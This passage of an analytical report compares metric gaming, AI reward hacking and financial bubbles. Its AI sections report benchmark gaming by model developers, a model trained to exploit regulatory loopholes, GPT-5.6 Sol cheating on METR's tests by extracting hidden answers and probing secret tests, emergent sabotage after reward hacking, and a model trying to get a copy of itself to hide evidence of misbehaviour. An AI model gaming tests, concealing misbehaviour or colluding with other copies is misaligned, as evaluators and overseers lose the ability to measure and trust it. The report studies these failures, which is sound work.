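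But the versions of a real model differ in quality, and this matters more than luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Luck may explain part of that difference. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain from testing must reflect a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

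That follows only if winning votes on the site is the same as being better for the model's users. If voters like a certain style, the version with that style is better at winning votes, and fresh votes will confirm its score. Collecting more votes removes the effect of luck but can't reveal whether the winning version is better for users.

To test whether companies can train for LMArena's ranking, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of data from the site. Raising the share of such data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions drawn from the site, but had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the test doesn't measure how people vote. Singh and colleagues point to a correlation of 98.6% between results on ArenaHard and on the site itself, but that correlation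 may not hold once somebody trains a model for one of the two. The experiment is therefore good evidence that companies can train for a particular test, but only suggests that they can do the same for the ranking.

LMArena's own rule shows how a safeguard can fail. The site said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so that no company can advertise the best score it got in testing. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company can satisfy the rule by releasing whichever version scored highest, and that this encourages gaming. LMArena replied to the general charge of favouritism that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows.

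Meta may also have gamed benchmarks more crudely. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the published Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

This case combines two of the failures in this report. The company is the agent in relation to the ranking, and it behaves like a school choosing which pupils to enter for an exam. It is also the regulator of its own 27 versions, and can select the one that suits the ranking best even though the versions, as agents, do nothing to influence the result.

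### Loopholes in rules written for people

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026) links metric gaming and reward hacking in another way, by training a model under rules that people have already gamed.

The researchers built 72 simulated sets of rules. For 32, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had later closed loopholes. An AI system drafted another 20, each with a planted loophole, and people refined them. The last 20 retold those cases in imaginary worlds. The model under training, Qwen3-30B, was given the rules and told how its result would be scored, then wrote a plan. It was not told to look for loopholes. A second AI model predicted the plan's outcome and scored it. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it, and training continued.

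The airline case gives one point for every dollar a traveller saves and 50 for arriving. The trained model's plan includes "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller books a cheaper flight to somewhere beyond their real destination and gets off at the stopover. It also includes taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would travel on without the passenger, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten loopholes that real amendments had addressed.

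The researchers compared training with three methods that left the model unchanged. This table gives the share of known loopholes that each one found.

| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Imaginary worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the score | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| One large batch of plans | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Breeding new plans from old ones | 53% | 52% | 59% |

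Training did best on the real rules, but the unchanged model found 54% of the loopholes in those rules in a single batch, and in the imaginary worlds that batch did better than training. Most of the ability therefore seems to have been there before training, so the results don't show that the model learned to find loopholes mainly by being rewarded for it. Four other models trained the same way found between 46% and 52% of the real loopholes.

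The model had also read a great deal of human writing, so it may have recalled well-known tricks such as hidden-city tickets rather than discovered them. In a case about American drug patents, the trained model found loopholes in roughly the order in which the authorities had dealt with them, first one that Congress closed in 2003 and then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013. This is much less remarkable in a model that has read about the history than it would be in one searching blindly. The imaginary worlds partly answer this doubt, because the model could not have read about them and still found at least half of the planted loopholes. However, the researchers based these loopholes on familiar patterns.

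Evidence about reward hacking often leaves it unclear whose goal a proxy has failed. This study is clearer than most because the later amendments record what lawmakers objected to. A serious limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that AI judges both what each plan would achieve and whether it matches a known loophole. People who checked 100 of those matches agreed with 93, so the matching is fairly reliable, but that doesn't show whether the plans would work on a real airline.

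This is the most direct comparison available for judging whether human metric gaming and AI reward hacking share a single structure. Given the same flawed rules, people and a training process arrived at many of the same exploits. But if the model is partly repeating what people did, the two sets of exploits are not independent, and the overlap is weaker evidence for a shared structure than it appears.

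### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that METR could not say how capable it was.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public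 model it had tested with the same set-up.

| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure |

All three ways of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated have drawbacks. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks most informative to METR. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

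This resembles the Bank of England's trouble with M3 in one respect, because as far as anyone has shown, nobody had rewarded GPT-5.6 Sol for a long time horizon either. The tasks still recorded passes and failures accurately, but passing no longer showed that the model could do the work, because it behaved differently from earlier models. Training that rewards passing tests is a plausible cause of the cheating, but an evaluation of a finished model can't establish that. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be specific to this test.

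(OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also started doing things nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage code and going along with users who had harmful aims.

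When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour largely went away. Both versions of the training rewarded the same acts, so the reward alone can't explain what else the model learned. One reading is that the model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. The study shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens on its own, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks where they would work.

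### Whether this is the same as human gaming

In about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, pursuing the proxy reduced the true reward. The programs had no language, no awareness of being scored and no habits learned from people, so confusion, greed and dishonesty in the agent can't be necessary for proxy failure. This counts against Burns's suggestion that the real cause is conflicting aims between people, and it supports John and colleagues' claim that a theory of proxy failure can do without intentions.

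The gold score fell even though Gao and colleagues knew that their proxies were imperfect, which is a reason to doubt that each failure is a separate error of judgement by whoever chose the proxy. Understanding the problem doesn't remove it, but someone who understands it and can measure the goal knows when to stop optimizing the proxy.

GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to describe as a blind process. It looked for the answer key, which makes sense only as a way of dealing with a test, and METR observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment. The tail hunters of Hanoi also relied on knowing how they were being assessed. OpenAI told METR about other incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

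Models' written reasoning is uncertain evidence here, as it was for the AI traders, so the likeness could be partly superficial. How often models recognize their own cheating also varies a good deal. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models reviewed the loopholes they had found and flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. A person who had found the same loopholes might also fail to see some of them as cheating, but probably not most.

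Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. They found that a larger model exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one, but this is little reassurance about systems that can work out how they are being scored. Greater ability could well give such systems more ways to raise the score without doing the task. The record rate of cheating that METR found fits that idea, but it comes from one model on one test.

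The blind process and the deliberate one can also occur in the same system. If working out how a test is marked leads to higher scores, training will favour models that do it. So training, which has no foresight in Bartlett's sense, can produce a model that has some, and that model can find exploits that training alone would miss.

This makes future evidence harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR says it might worry more if a later model seemed to misbehave much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

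## Whether market bubbles fit the pattern

In school tests, hospital targets and AI rewards, a regulator picked the measure for a purpose, whereas the price of a house or a share emerges from many separate trades without anyone choosing it for a purpose. Before asking whether a bubble is a case of proxy failure, one has to decide who fills each role, and there are at least three ways to do that.

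| Setting | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traders chasing a price | The market as a whole | Savings go to the assets worth most | Traders | The asset's price |
| Fund management | Clients | Skilled investing | Fund managers | Recent returns |
| Mortgage lending | Investors who buy loans | Loans that borrowers repay | Lenders | Borrowers' credit scores |

Clients do actually choose managers based on returns, and investors did buy mortgages based on credit scores. The market as a whole has no purpose, so when traders chase a price, the analyst has to supply the goal, as with the peahens. But bubbles occur in prices, and only the traders' case is about the price itself.

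### Guessing what others will guess

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice. A sensible reader ignores their own taste and picks the faces they expect other readers to pick. The others do the same, so everyone tries to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

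A buyer who plans to resell a share is in a similar position. If the share pays a dividend of 5 a year forever and buyers want a return of 5%, it is worth 5/0.05, or 100. But a buyer who expects to resell it for 120 next year can pay up to (120 + 5)/1.05, or about 119, while agreeing that it is worth 100. The economists Doblas-Madrid and Lansing describe the difference as the value of an option to sell to a "greater fool".

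If the newspaper wanted to know which faces were prettiest, its contest would be a proxy, and readers could win it without judging beauty, much as Hanoi residents could collect tails without reducing the number of rats. But a resident could breed rats for profit whatever the neighbours did. A reader who picks an unusual face wins nothing unless others pick it too, and a trader who pays 119 needs somebody else to pay 120.

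### A bubble in which nobody makes a mistake

The greater fool needn't be a fool. Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson showed this in *Bubbles, Rational Expectations and Financial Markets* (1982). Their argument starts from the condition that a buyer must expect to earn the required return:

price today = (dividend + expected price next year) / 1.05

A constant price of 100 satisfies this equation. So does 100 plus a bubble, as long as people expect the bubble to grow by 5% a year on average. Now suppose that each year the bubble has a 90% chance of surviving and a 10% chance of vanishing. To grow by 5% on average, it must grow in the years it survives by a factor of

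1.05 / 0.9 = 1.167

or 16.7%. If the bubble starts at 10, so that the share costs 110, its path is as follows.

| Years survived | Chance of lasting that long | Bubble | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11.7 | 111.7 |
| 5 | 59% | 21.6 | 121.6 |
| 10 | 35% | 46.7 | 146.7 |
| 20 | 12% | 218 | 318 |

Someone who buys at 110 has a 90% chance of ending the year with 116.7, counting the dividend, and a 10% chance of ending it with 105. The average is 115.5, 5% more than the buyer paid. The extra growth in good years compensates for the risk of a crash.

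*Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation* (1995), a survey published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes that investors in such a bubble can be acting rationally even if they are certain it will eventually collapse. It adds that the bubble's chance of survival could change with its age or size. If that chance dropped to 50%, the bubble would have to more than double in the next year to keep buyers interested.

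Every trader in this story knows the share is worth 100, so nobody is making a mistake, and nobody is gaming a measure. Optimisation pressure doesn't explain why the bubble exists either, because the same traders with the same incentives could equally well have settled on a price of 100. If bubbles work this way, they are not a Goodhart effect in any useful sense.

But *Bubbles and Crises* (Allen and Gale, 2000) cites a result by Jean Tirole that such a bubble isn't consistent with rational behaviour if trading has a known end or the number of traders is finite. If everyone knows that a share makes its last payment in year 30, nobody will overpay for it that year. So nobody will overpay in year 29 in the hope of reselling it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The laboratory shares had an end date, so those bubbles need another explanation. A fixed group of traders has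 no outsider to sell to, so somebody in the group must be left with an asset that pays less than it cost.

Buyers must also be able to afford the bubble. Suppose it starts at a tenth of their combined yearly income and grows by 16.7% a year, while their income grows by 3%. The bubble would exceed their whole income after about 19 years. Rational buyers would foresee this, and the same backward reasoning would stop the bubble from forming. A good substitute has a similar effect. If builders can put up identical houses for 200,000 each, no buyer can expect to resell one for much more than that.

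Finally, a rational bubble can't start on an asset that didn't already have one. If the bubble is zero today, its expected value next year must also be zero. It can't be negative, because a negative bubble would grow until the price fell below zero. With no negative values to offset positive ones, next year's bubble must be zero for certain. On this theory, if internet shares had a bubble in 1999, they had one from the day they first traded.

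These conditions make the rational bubble a poor description of most real booms. Allen and Gale add that these models don't explain what starts or ends a bubble. The theory is more useful as a proof that overpricing can occur without mistakes or cheating. This refutes the claim that every possible bubble must share a cause with the Hanoi bounty.

A bubble also need not be harmful. A banknote pays no dividend, so its fundamental value is zero and its entire price is a bubble by the usual definition. Doblas-Madrid and Lansing note that one branch of the theory equates a bubble with the liquidity benefit that such money provides. People are better off using banknotes than bartering, even though a banknote's price is a very poor measure of its future payments.

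### Managers who share gains but not losses

When fund managers do the trading, bubbles have a more familiar structure, in which a client pays an agent by results. In *Churning Bubbles* (1993), Allen and Gorton assume that managers know more than the clients who hire them. Some managers then trade without new information, for the chance of a profit at their clients' expense. As a result, assets can trade above their fundamental value.

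Suppose a manager keeps 20% of any gain on a client's money and bears none of the losses. An asset costs 100, and the manager has an even chance of reselling it at 130 or at 60. It returns 95 on average, so someone buying it with their own money would lose 5 on average. But the manager earns 6 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls, for an average gain of 3. The client ends up with 124 or 60, an average of 92.

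The client wants a skilled manager but can see only returns, and a manager can produce a high return through skill or by gambling. Some of the failure is open, because one year's return would be a noisy guide to skill even if every manager were honest. The failure becomes closed when managers take gambles they would refuse if the losses were their own.

Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel (2004) found that hedge funds bought technology shares during the dot-com bubble instead of betting against them. This is evidence that some professionals knowingly bought overpriced shares, but it doesn't show that their contracts led them to do so. A fund that correctly expects prices to keep rising for six months might buy even if its manager had to share the losses.

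### Borrowers who can walk away

Allen and Gale moved the problem from fund managers to people who invest with borrowed money. In their model, investors have no wealth of their own and borrow from banks. The banks can't see what the investors buy and can't tell valuable assets from worthless ones. They can only offer loans at an interest rate that doesn't depend on the loan's size or on how the investment turns out.

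Suppose a building will be worth either 168 or 42 next year, with equal chances. The average is 105, so at an interest rate of 5% the building is worth 100 today. An investor who borrows the full price P will owe 1.05 × P. If the building is worth 168, the investor repays the bank and keeps the difference. If it is worth 42, the investor defaults and loses nothing. The purchase is therefore attractive at any price below 160, the price at which the debt would equal 168.

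Competition between borrowers pushes the price up towards 160, though in the model a personal cost of investing keeps it below that limit. At a price of 150, the bank would be owed 157.5 but would get back only about 100 on average. Overpaying is worthwhile for the borrowers even if they judge the building's prospects correctly and never resell it.

The borrower's profit works like a badly weighted performance measure. It includes what happens when the building does well but leaves out what happens when it does badly, much as a measure in Baker's model can include one task and leave out another. So the mathematics of distorted incentives applies, with good and bad outcomes in place of tasks.

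Credit also affects how high prices go and when they crash. Later in their analysis, Allen and Gale assume that investors consider how much banks will lend in future. Investors who expect lending to grow pay more today, and they may then need that growth to be large to repay their loans. A crisis can therefore occur even if credit never shrinks, because it grows by less than borrowers needed.

In their historical examples, governments or central banks loosen credit, asset prices climb for years, and then prices collapse and borrowers default. Japan's main share index rose from around 10,000 in 1985 to 38,916 in December 1989, then fell to 20,222 by October 1990 after the Bank of Japan raised interest rates. In Mexico, bank lending to private firms rose from about 10% of GDP in the late 1980s to 40% in 1994. Britain's property boom of 1972 and 1973, which followed the removal of lending ceilings,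 fits the same sequence.

The sequence doesn't prove that loss-shifting was the cause. Bankers and borrowers who expected prices to keep rising would also have lent and borrowed more, and many laboratory bubbles formed among traders who couldn't pass their losses to a lender. Still, the model predicts that overpricing should be worst for risky assets that people can buy mostly with other people's money, and a theory of general optimism doesn't predict this.

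In both agency models, the bubble is a by-product. The measure that fails is a manager's return or a borrower's profit. Agents respond to that measure in ways that push up the asset's price, which nobody was using to judge anything.

### Credit scores after lenders began selling their loans

The mortgage market before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 is the clearest financial example of a measure that became unreliable once people relied on it. American lenders had increasingly turned to securitisation, bundling loans together and selling them to investors. The investors couldn't interview the borrowers, so they relied on what economists call hard information, such as a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

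A lender can also collect soft information, which is difficult to prove to anyone else, such as whether the borrower's job will last or whether the appraiser inflated the value of the house. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that lenders stop collecting this information when they expect to sell the loan.

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants with the same credit score, each asking for a $100 loan. Ten of them will default and repay nothing, and the lender can identify them by spending $2 per applicant on checks. The checks cost $200 in total and save $1,000 if the lender keeps the loans. If it instead sells every loan at a price that depends only on the score, the checks save it nothing and lose it ten sales. It therefore stops checking, and the default rate on loans at that score rises from zero to 10%, although nobody's score has changed.

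Rajan and colleagues looked for this effect in data on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Over the same period, the share of the variation in interest rates explained by credit scores and loan-to-value ratios rose from about 3% to almost 50%, which is what one would expect if lenders had stopped using other information.

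They then fitted a statistical model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation spread. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the home's value, or little documentation, for whom soft information should matter most. As a check, they fitted a model to loans from part of the early period and tested it on loans with little documentation from 1999 and 2000. The average error was about zero, so applying the method to new loans doesn't by itself produce the error.

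The average credit score in their data rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, while the share of loans with limited or no documentation rose from about 25% to 45%. An investor who looked only at scores would have thought borrowers were becoming safer.

This matches Goodhart's original sentence better than most modern examples, because a statistical regularity collapsed when people used it to make decisions. Rajan and colleagues describe it as a case of the Lucas critique. It also has the incentive the M3 episode lacked, since lenders earned more by producing loans that scored well. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) emphasize this incentive more in the published version, writing that lenders had a reason to make loans that looked good on reported characteristics even if unreported ones were worse.

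Falling house prices could produce a similar pattern of errors, because borrowers with weak finances are probably the first to default when prices drop. But Rajan and colleagues found that their model underpredicted defaults even on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. When they controlled for later changes in house prices and kept updating the model, about half of the error remained.

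*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) raises a more serious objection. The paper tested default models on millions of American mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including many that lenders had kept. Private securitisation of the kind Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared after 2008, yet the models still predicted badly when applied to loans from other years. Machine-learning methods had the same problem. Kiefer and Mayock blame changes in the economy. Loans with the same credit score and size can turn out very differently depending on what later happens to jobs and house prices, and borrowers' expectations about house prices can be right in one period and wrong in the next.

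The objection shows that a default model can break without any change in lenders' incentives, but those incentives may still have done harm before 2007. Both explanations can be true, in which case the failure was partly closed and partly open, in the terms used earlier. The half of the error that remained after the controls is a rough upper estimate of the share caused by lenders' behaviour.

The failure described so far is in a score, not a price, so it is not itself a bubble, but it may have helped cause one. Investors who underestimated defaults supplied cheap credit, which helped people bid for houses. A boom can in turn make the score less reliable. *Asset Price Booms and Macroeconomic Policy* (2020) cites work by Asriyan, Laeven and Martin in which booms weaken lenders' reasons to screen borrowers. A lender who expects to recover the money by selling the house has less reason to check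 whether the borrower will pay.

### Adding ".com" to a company's name

During the internet boom, companies could also game a proxy directly. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that changed their names to ones ending in ".com". In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than expected. The gain was similar regardless of how involved the company was with the internet, and it didn't fade in the period after the announcement.

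The roles are as clear as in Hanoi. Investors wanted companies with good prospects online and used the name as a sign of those prospects. Companies could get the name by building an internet business or by filing paperwork. Rau writes on his website that academics regard name changes as essentially cosmetic, and that in hot markets investors buy companies with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry.

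Companies that had little to do with the internet made similar gains after changing their names, which is hard to explain if a new name signals a real change of plan, though such a change could explain the gains at some companies. The effect also lasted, which suggests that markets don't always see through gaming quickly, although a study published in 2001 couldn't follow the shares for long after the crash.

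The name changes don't explain the boom, however. A company had a reason to add ".com" only because internet shares were already expensive. Something else had started the bubble, and the gaming probably spread it to companies it would otherwise have missed.

### Beliefs that defeat themselves and beliefs that fulfil themselves

Goodhart's Law describes a regularity that stops holding when people act on it. In a bubble, acting on the belief that prices will rise seems to make the belief true, because the buying pushes prices up. This is the main reason to doubt that bubbles fit Goodhart's Law.

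Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) supply a way to make the contrast exact in *Performative Prediction*, a paper on machine-learning models whose predictions change what they predict. They call a prediction "performatively stable" if it is still the best one after people have reacted to it. In the simplest case,

outcome = a + b × prediction

where b is how strongly people's reactions push the outcome. If b is negative, the prediction undermines itself. If b is positive, it partly brings itself about.

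Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safer a borrower's credit score looks, the less carefully lenders check the borrower, so that the default rate is 15 − 0.5 × the predicted rate, in percentage points. If a model based on old data predicts 4%, the actual rate will be 13%. If analysts then raise the prediction to 13%, lenders check more carefully and the rate drops to 8.5%. Further updates settle at 10%, the only prediction that comes true after people act on it. Borrowers still default much more often at that point than they did when lenders checked.

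In Saxena and colleagues' forecasting market, by contrast, b is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If every trader forecasts a price of 100, they are off by only 1.9, even though the asset is worth 60. A trader who judged the forecast by its accuracy would have little reason to change it.

If people keep replacing a constant forecast with the latest price, the price gradually returns to 60. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the data don't react too strongly to the predictions. (In the simple equation, b has to lie between −1 and 1.) But traders can also forecast growth. If everyone expects a price of 60 plus a bubble that grows by 5% a year, the price will match that forecast, whatever the size of the bubble. There are then infinitely many self-confirming forecasts, and checking them against prices can't show which one reflects what the asset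 is worth.

In a bubble, beliefs about the price predict it more accurately, while the price becomes a worse guide to value. The second change looks like a failing proxy. In most Goodhart cases, though, the bad proxy eventually disappoints the person relying on it, as the rat corpses and tails disappointed the officials in Hanoi, whereas a person relying on the price in a bubble makes money until the bubble bursts.

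*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) presents markets as an example of the same structure as Goodhart's law, but overlooks the difference between self-defeating and self-reinforcing effects. It quotes the trader Bruce Kovner, who described a self-defeating effect: a price pattern gives more false signals the more speculators watch it. It then says that George Soros "formalized the same insight" in his theory of reflexivity, which is largely about beliefs that reinforce themselves. The paper's equation doesn't distinguish between the two effects, because it describes a proxy with a fixed amount of random noise and nothing in it changes when people act on the measure.

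### When prices change what they measure

The investor George Soros set out his theory of reflexivity in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), arguing that market prices can change fundamentals as well as reflect them. Real estate trusts were one of his examples. Suppose a trust has a million shares and property worth 10 per share, but enthusiastic investors bid the shares up to 20. If the trust sells another million shares at that price, it will have 30 million in property and cash for two million shares, which raises its assets per share from 10 to 15.

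Investors' enthusiasm has partly justified itself by increasing the assets behind each share by 50%. The shares are still overpriced at 20, and the buyers of the new shares have paid for the original owners' gain. If the price falls below the value of the assets behind each share, the trust can no longer grow this way, and the process stops or reverses.

This is hard to describe as a proxy failure because the price is supposed to measure fundamental value, but here fundamental value depends on the price. An official who paid for rat tails might change the number of rats, but the goal of having fewer rats did not change. With a reflexive asset, an analyst has to specify whether the goal is the trust's value before the issue, its value now, or its value when the enthusiasm ends.

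In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a different way that relying on prices affects the prices themselves. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, and the information would never get into the prices. So as long as research costs money, prices can reflect only part of what it would reveal.

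Suppose researching a share costs each trader 1,000 a year, and the traders who do it split 20,000 in profits. Twenty traders will find it worthwhile. If ten of them stop and trust the price instead, the price becomes less accurate. The ten who continue earn at least 2,000 each, which attracts others back.

The closest parallel to Goodhart's law in market theory is that a price becomes less reliable as more people use it as a substitute for research. The damage is limited because research becomes more profitable when fewer traders are informed. Relying on the price in this way also makes it noisy, with errors in both directions, but doesn't by itself push it far above value for years.

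The comparison helps explain what went wrong with mortgages. A trader who discovers that a share is overpriced can profit by selling it, but a lender who discovered that a borrower was about to lose their job couldn't sell that knowledge to investors, who had no way to verify it. Lenders therefore gained no more from careful research as credit scores became less reliable, so they had no new incentive to go back to checking borrowers.

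### Which parts of a bubble fit

We can sort these cases by asking what would remain if nobody were rewarded based on the measure. Lenders who had to keep their loans would have gone on checking borrowers, if Rajan and colleagues are right. Companies would have had little reason to add ".com" to their names if investors had ignored names. Managers and borrowers who shared fully in losses wouldn't overpay on purpose. These parts of a boom have the same structure as metric gaming, in which a regulator rewards agents based on an imperfect measure and the agents have more than one way to score well.

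Traders investing their own money have no such regulator. In a rational bubble they buy because they expect to resell, and they would still do so without bonuses or credit scores. Buyers who extrapolate from past rises also need no regulator. Their buying tends to produce the rise they expect, so if last year's rise can be seen as a proxy for next year's, it works best while most people are using it. These parts of a boom share at most a pattern with the Hanoi bounty.

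A real boom can involve both bad incentives and self-fulfilling expectations. *Bubbles and self-fulfilling crises* combines them in a model that takes its risk-shifting investors from Allen and Gale and lets the supply of credit respond to conditions. The same economy can then settle at different levels of lending, asset prices and output, depending partly on what people expect. In the model, bad incentives cause the overpricing, but a self-fulfilling loss of confidence can end it.

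The American housing boom probably had a similar mixture of causes. Lenders had a measure they could exploit, some borrowers could walk away from their losses, and many buyers expected prices to keep rising. Rajan and colleagues' estimates concern errors in predicting defaults, so even the half that remains after their controls can't be converted into a share of the rise in house prices. None of these studies measured how much each cause contributed, so they don't justify calling the whole episode an example of Goodhart's law.

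## Whether remedies carry over from one case to another

If metric gaming, reward hacking and bubbles have one cause, a remedy that removes it in one case should work in the others, and for the same reason. The reason matters because closing the schools, deleting the AI system and shutting the stock exchange would end all three failures without showing that they have a common cause.

### One job done by different parts

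The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely used definition of a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. The philosopher James Woodward adds that a model of a mechanism must show how the result would change if someone altered one of the parts. So a diagram of proxy failure that fits both schools and AI training describes a shared mechanism only if it also predicts what happens in each when somebody changes the reward.

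The parts can be made of different materials. Philosophers call a kind multiply realisable if different physical arrangements can play the same role, as a spring-loaded bar and a sticky board can both be mousetraps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives temperature as another example. In a gas it is the average energy of the molecules' motion, in a solid it is a somewhat different quantity, and even a vacuum with no molecules can have a temperature. Jerry Fodor argued from multiple realisability that a science can have its own laws about things with no physical make-up in common.

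Proxy failure might likewise be a kind defined by a role rather than by particular parts. If so, remedies that concern the role should carry over from one case to another, while remedies that concern the parts may not. For example, contact with a colder object cools a hot gas as well as a hot solid, but a new spring repairs only the sort of mousetrap that uses one.

Jaegwon Kim was more doubtful and questioned whether multiply realised kinds can figure in causal explanations, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*. He preferred a separate explanation for each kind of structure. He also pointed to the success of neuroscience. Researchers study macaque vision to learn about human vision, which would be a poor method if the two brains worked in unrelated ways. By the same reasoning, if a fix borrowed from AI training worked for hospital managers, that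 would be evidence of a common mechanism.

Some philosophers think a theory explains by unification, which means deriving many facts from a few patterns of reasoning. By that standard, a single model covering both typists and training runs would explain something even if the two had no parts in common. But people might not be able to work out from the model what to change in either case, just as they can't work out where to oil a pendulum from the equation it shares with an electrical circuit.

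### Weaker incentives

Agents have less reason to fake a score when the reward for it is smaller. Cheating in Chicago's low-achieving classrooms rose when the stakes rose, so lowering the stakes would probably have reduced it.

A developer who weakens the reward gets less hacking but also less learning. Weakening teachers' bonuses reduces gaming in the same way, but less is lost because teachers still do useful work without a bonus.

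A smaller bonus doesn't help when a fund manager keeps 20% of any gain and bears no losses. In the earlier example, the manager expects to earn 3 from an even gamble that could gain 30 or lose 40. With only 1% of the gain, the manager would still expect to earn 0.15, so the gamble would still be worth taking. Bearing some of the losses changes the decision. A manager who takes 20% of gains and 15% of losses stands to gain 6 or lose 6, and any larger share of the losses makes the gamble unattractive.

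Manheim suggests relaxing the pressure in a different way, by paying people for reaching a fixed standard instead of for every extra point. Salespeople with a set target have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers. But fixed standards and limits can also distort behavior. When American schools had to get pupils over a pass mark, some teachers neglected the pupils furthest below it. Manheim also describes how, once airlines had to record their crews' duty hours, they tried to schedule staff as close to the legal maximum as they could. The crews may now be more overworked than before the rule.

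A regulator can also use the measure only to find problems, without attaching a reward, though it may be hard to keep rewards out. Manheim gives the example of a British reading check for young pupils, which helped identify children at risk of falling behind but soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

### Discounting high scores

Selecting on noisy estimates leads to disappointment even when nobody games them. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this *The Optimizer's Curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. If a manager estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project tends to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

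If all the projects are equally good and the errors follow a normal curve, the highest of three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the highest of ten is 1.54 too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the pages of the original paper that contain these figures. Disappointment is smaller when the projects differ in true value. If three projects' true values are one standard deviation apart, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

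The manager picked the project with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the best project's. Its true value is no higher than the best project's. Estimate minus true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen project as for the best one. For the best project that difference averages zero, so for the chosen project it averages zero or more.

This proof doesn't depend on what the options are or how the errors are distributed. It applies equally to schools, 27 versions of a language model and rival bidders for a house, as long as the estimates are right on average.

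The remedy is to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand, as the firm does when it halves its interview scores. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply those prior expectations. A blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), says that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate part of the prior from the whole group of options. For example, if the interview scores have a variance of 2 and repeated interviews show that noise accounts for 1, the remaining 1 must come from real differences between applicants.

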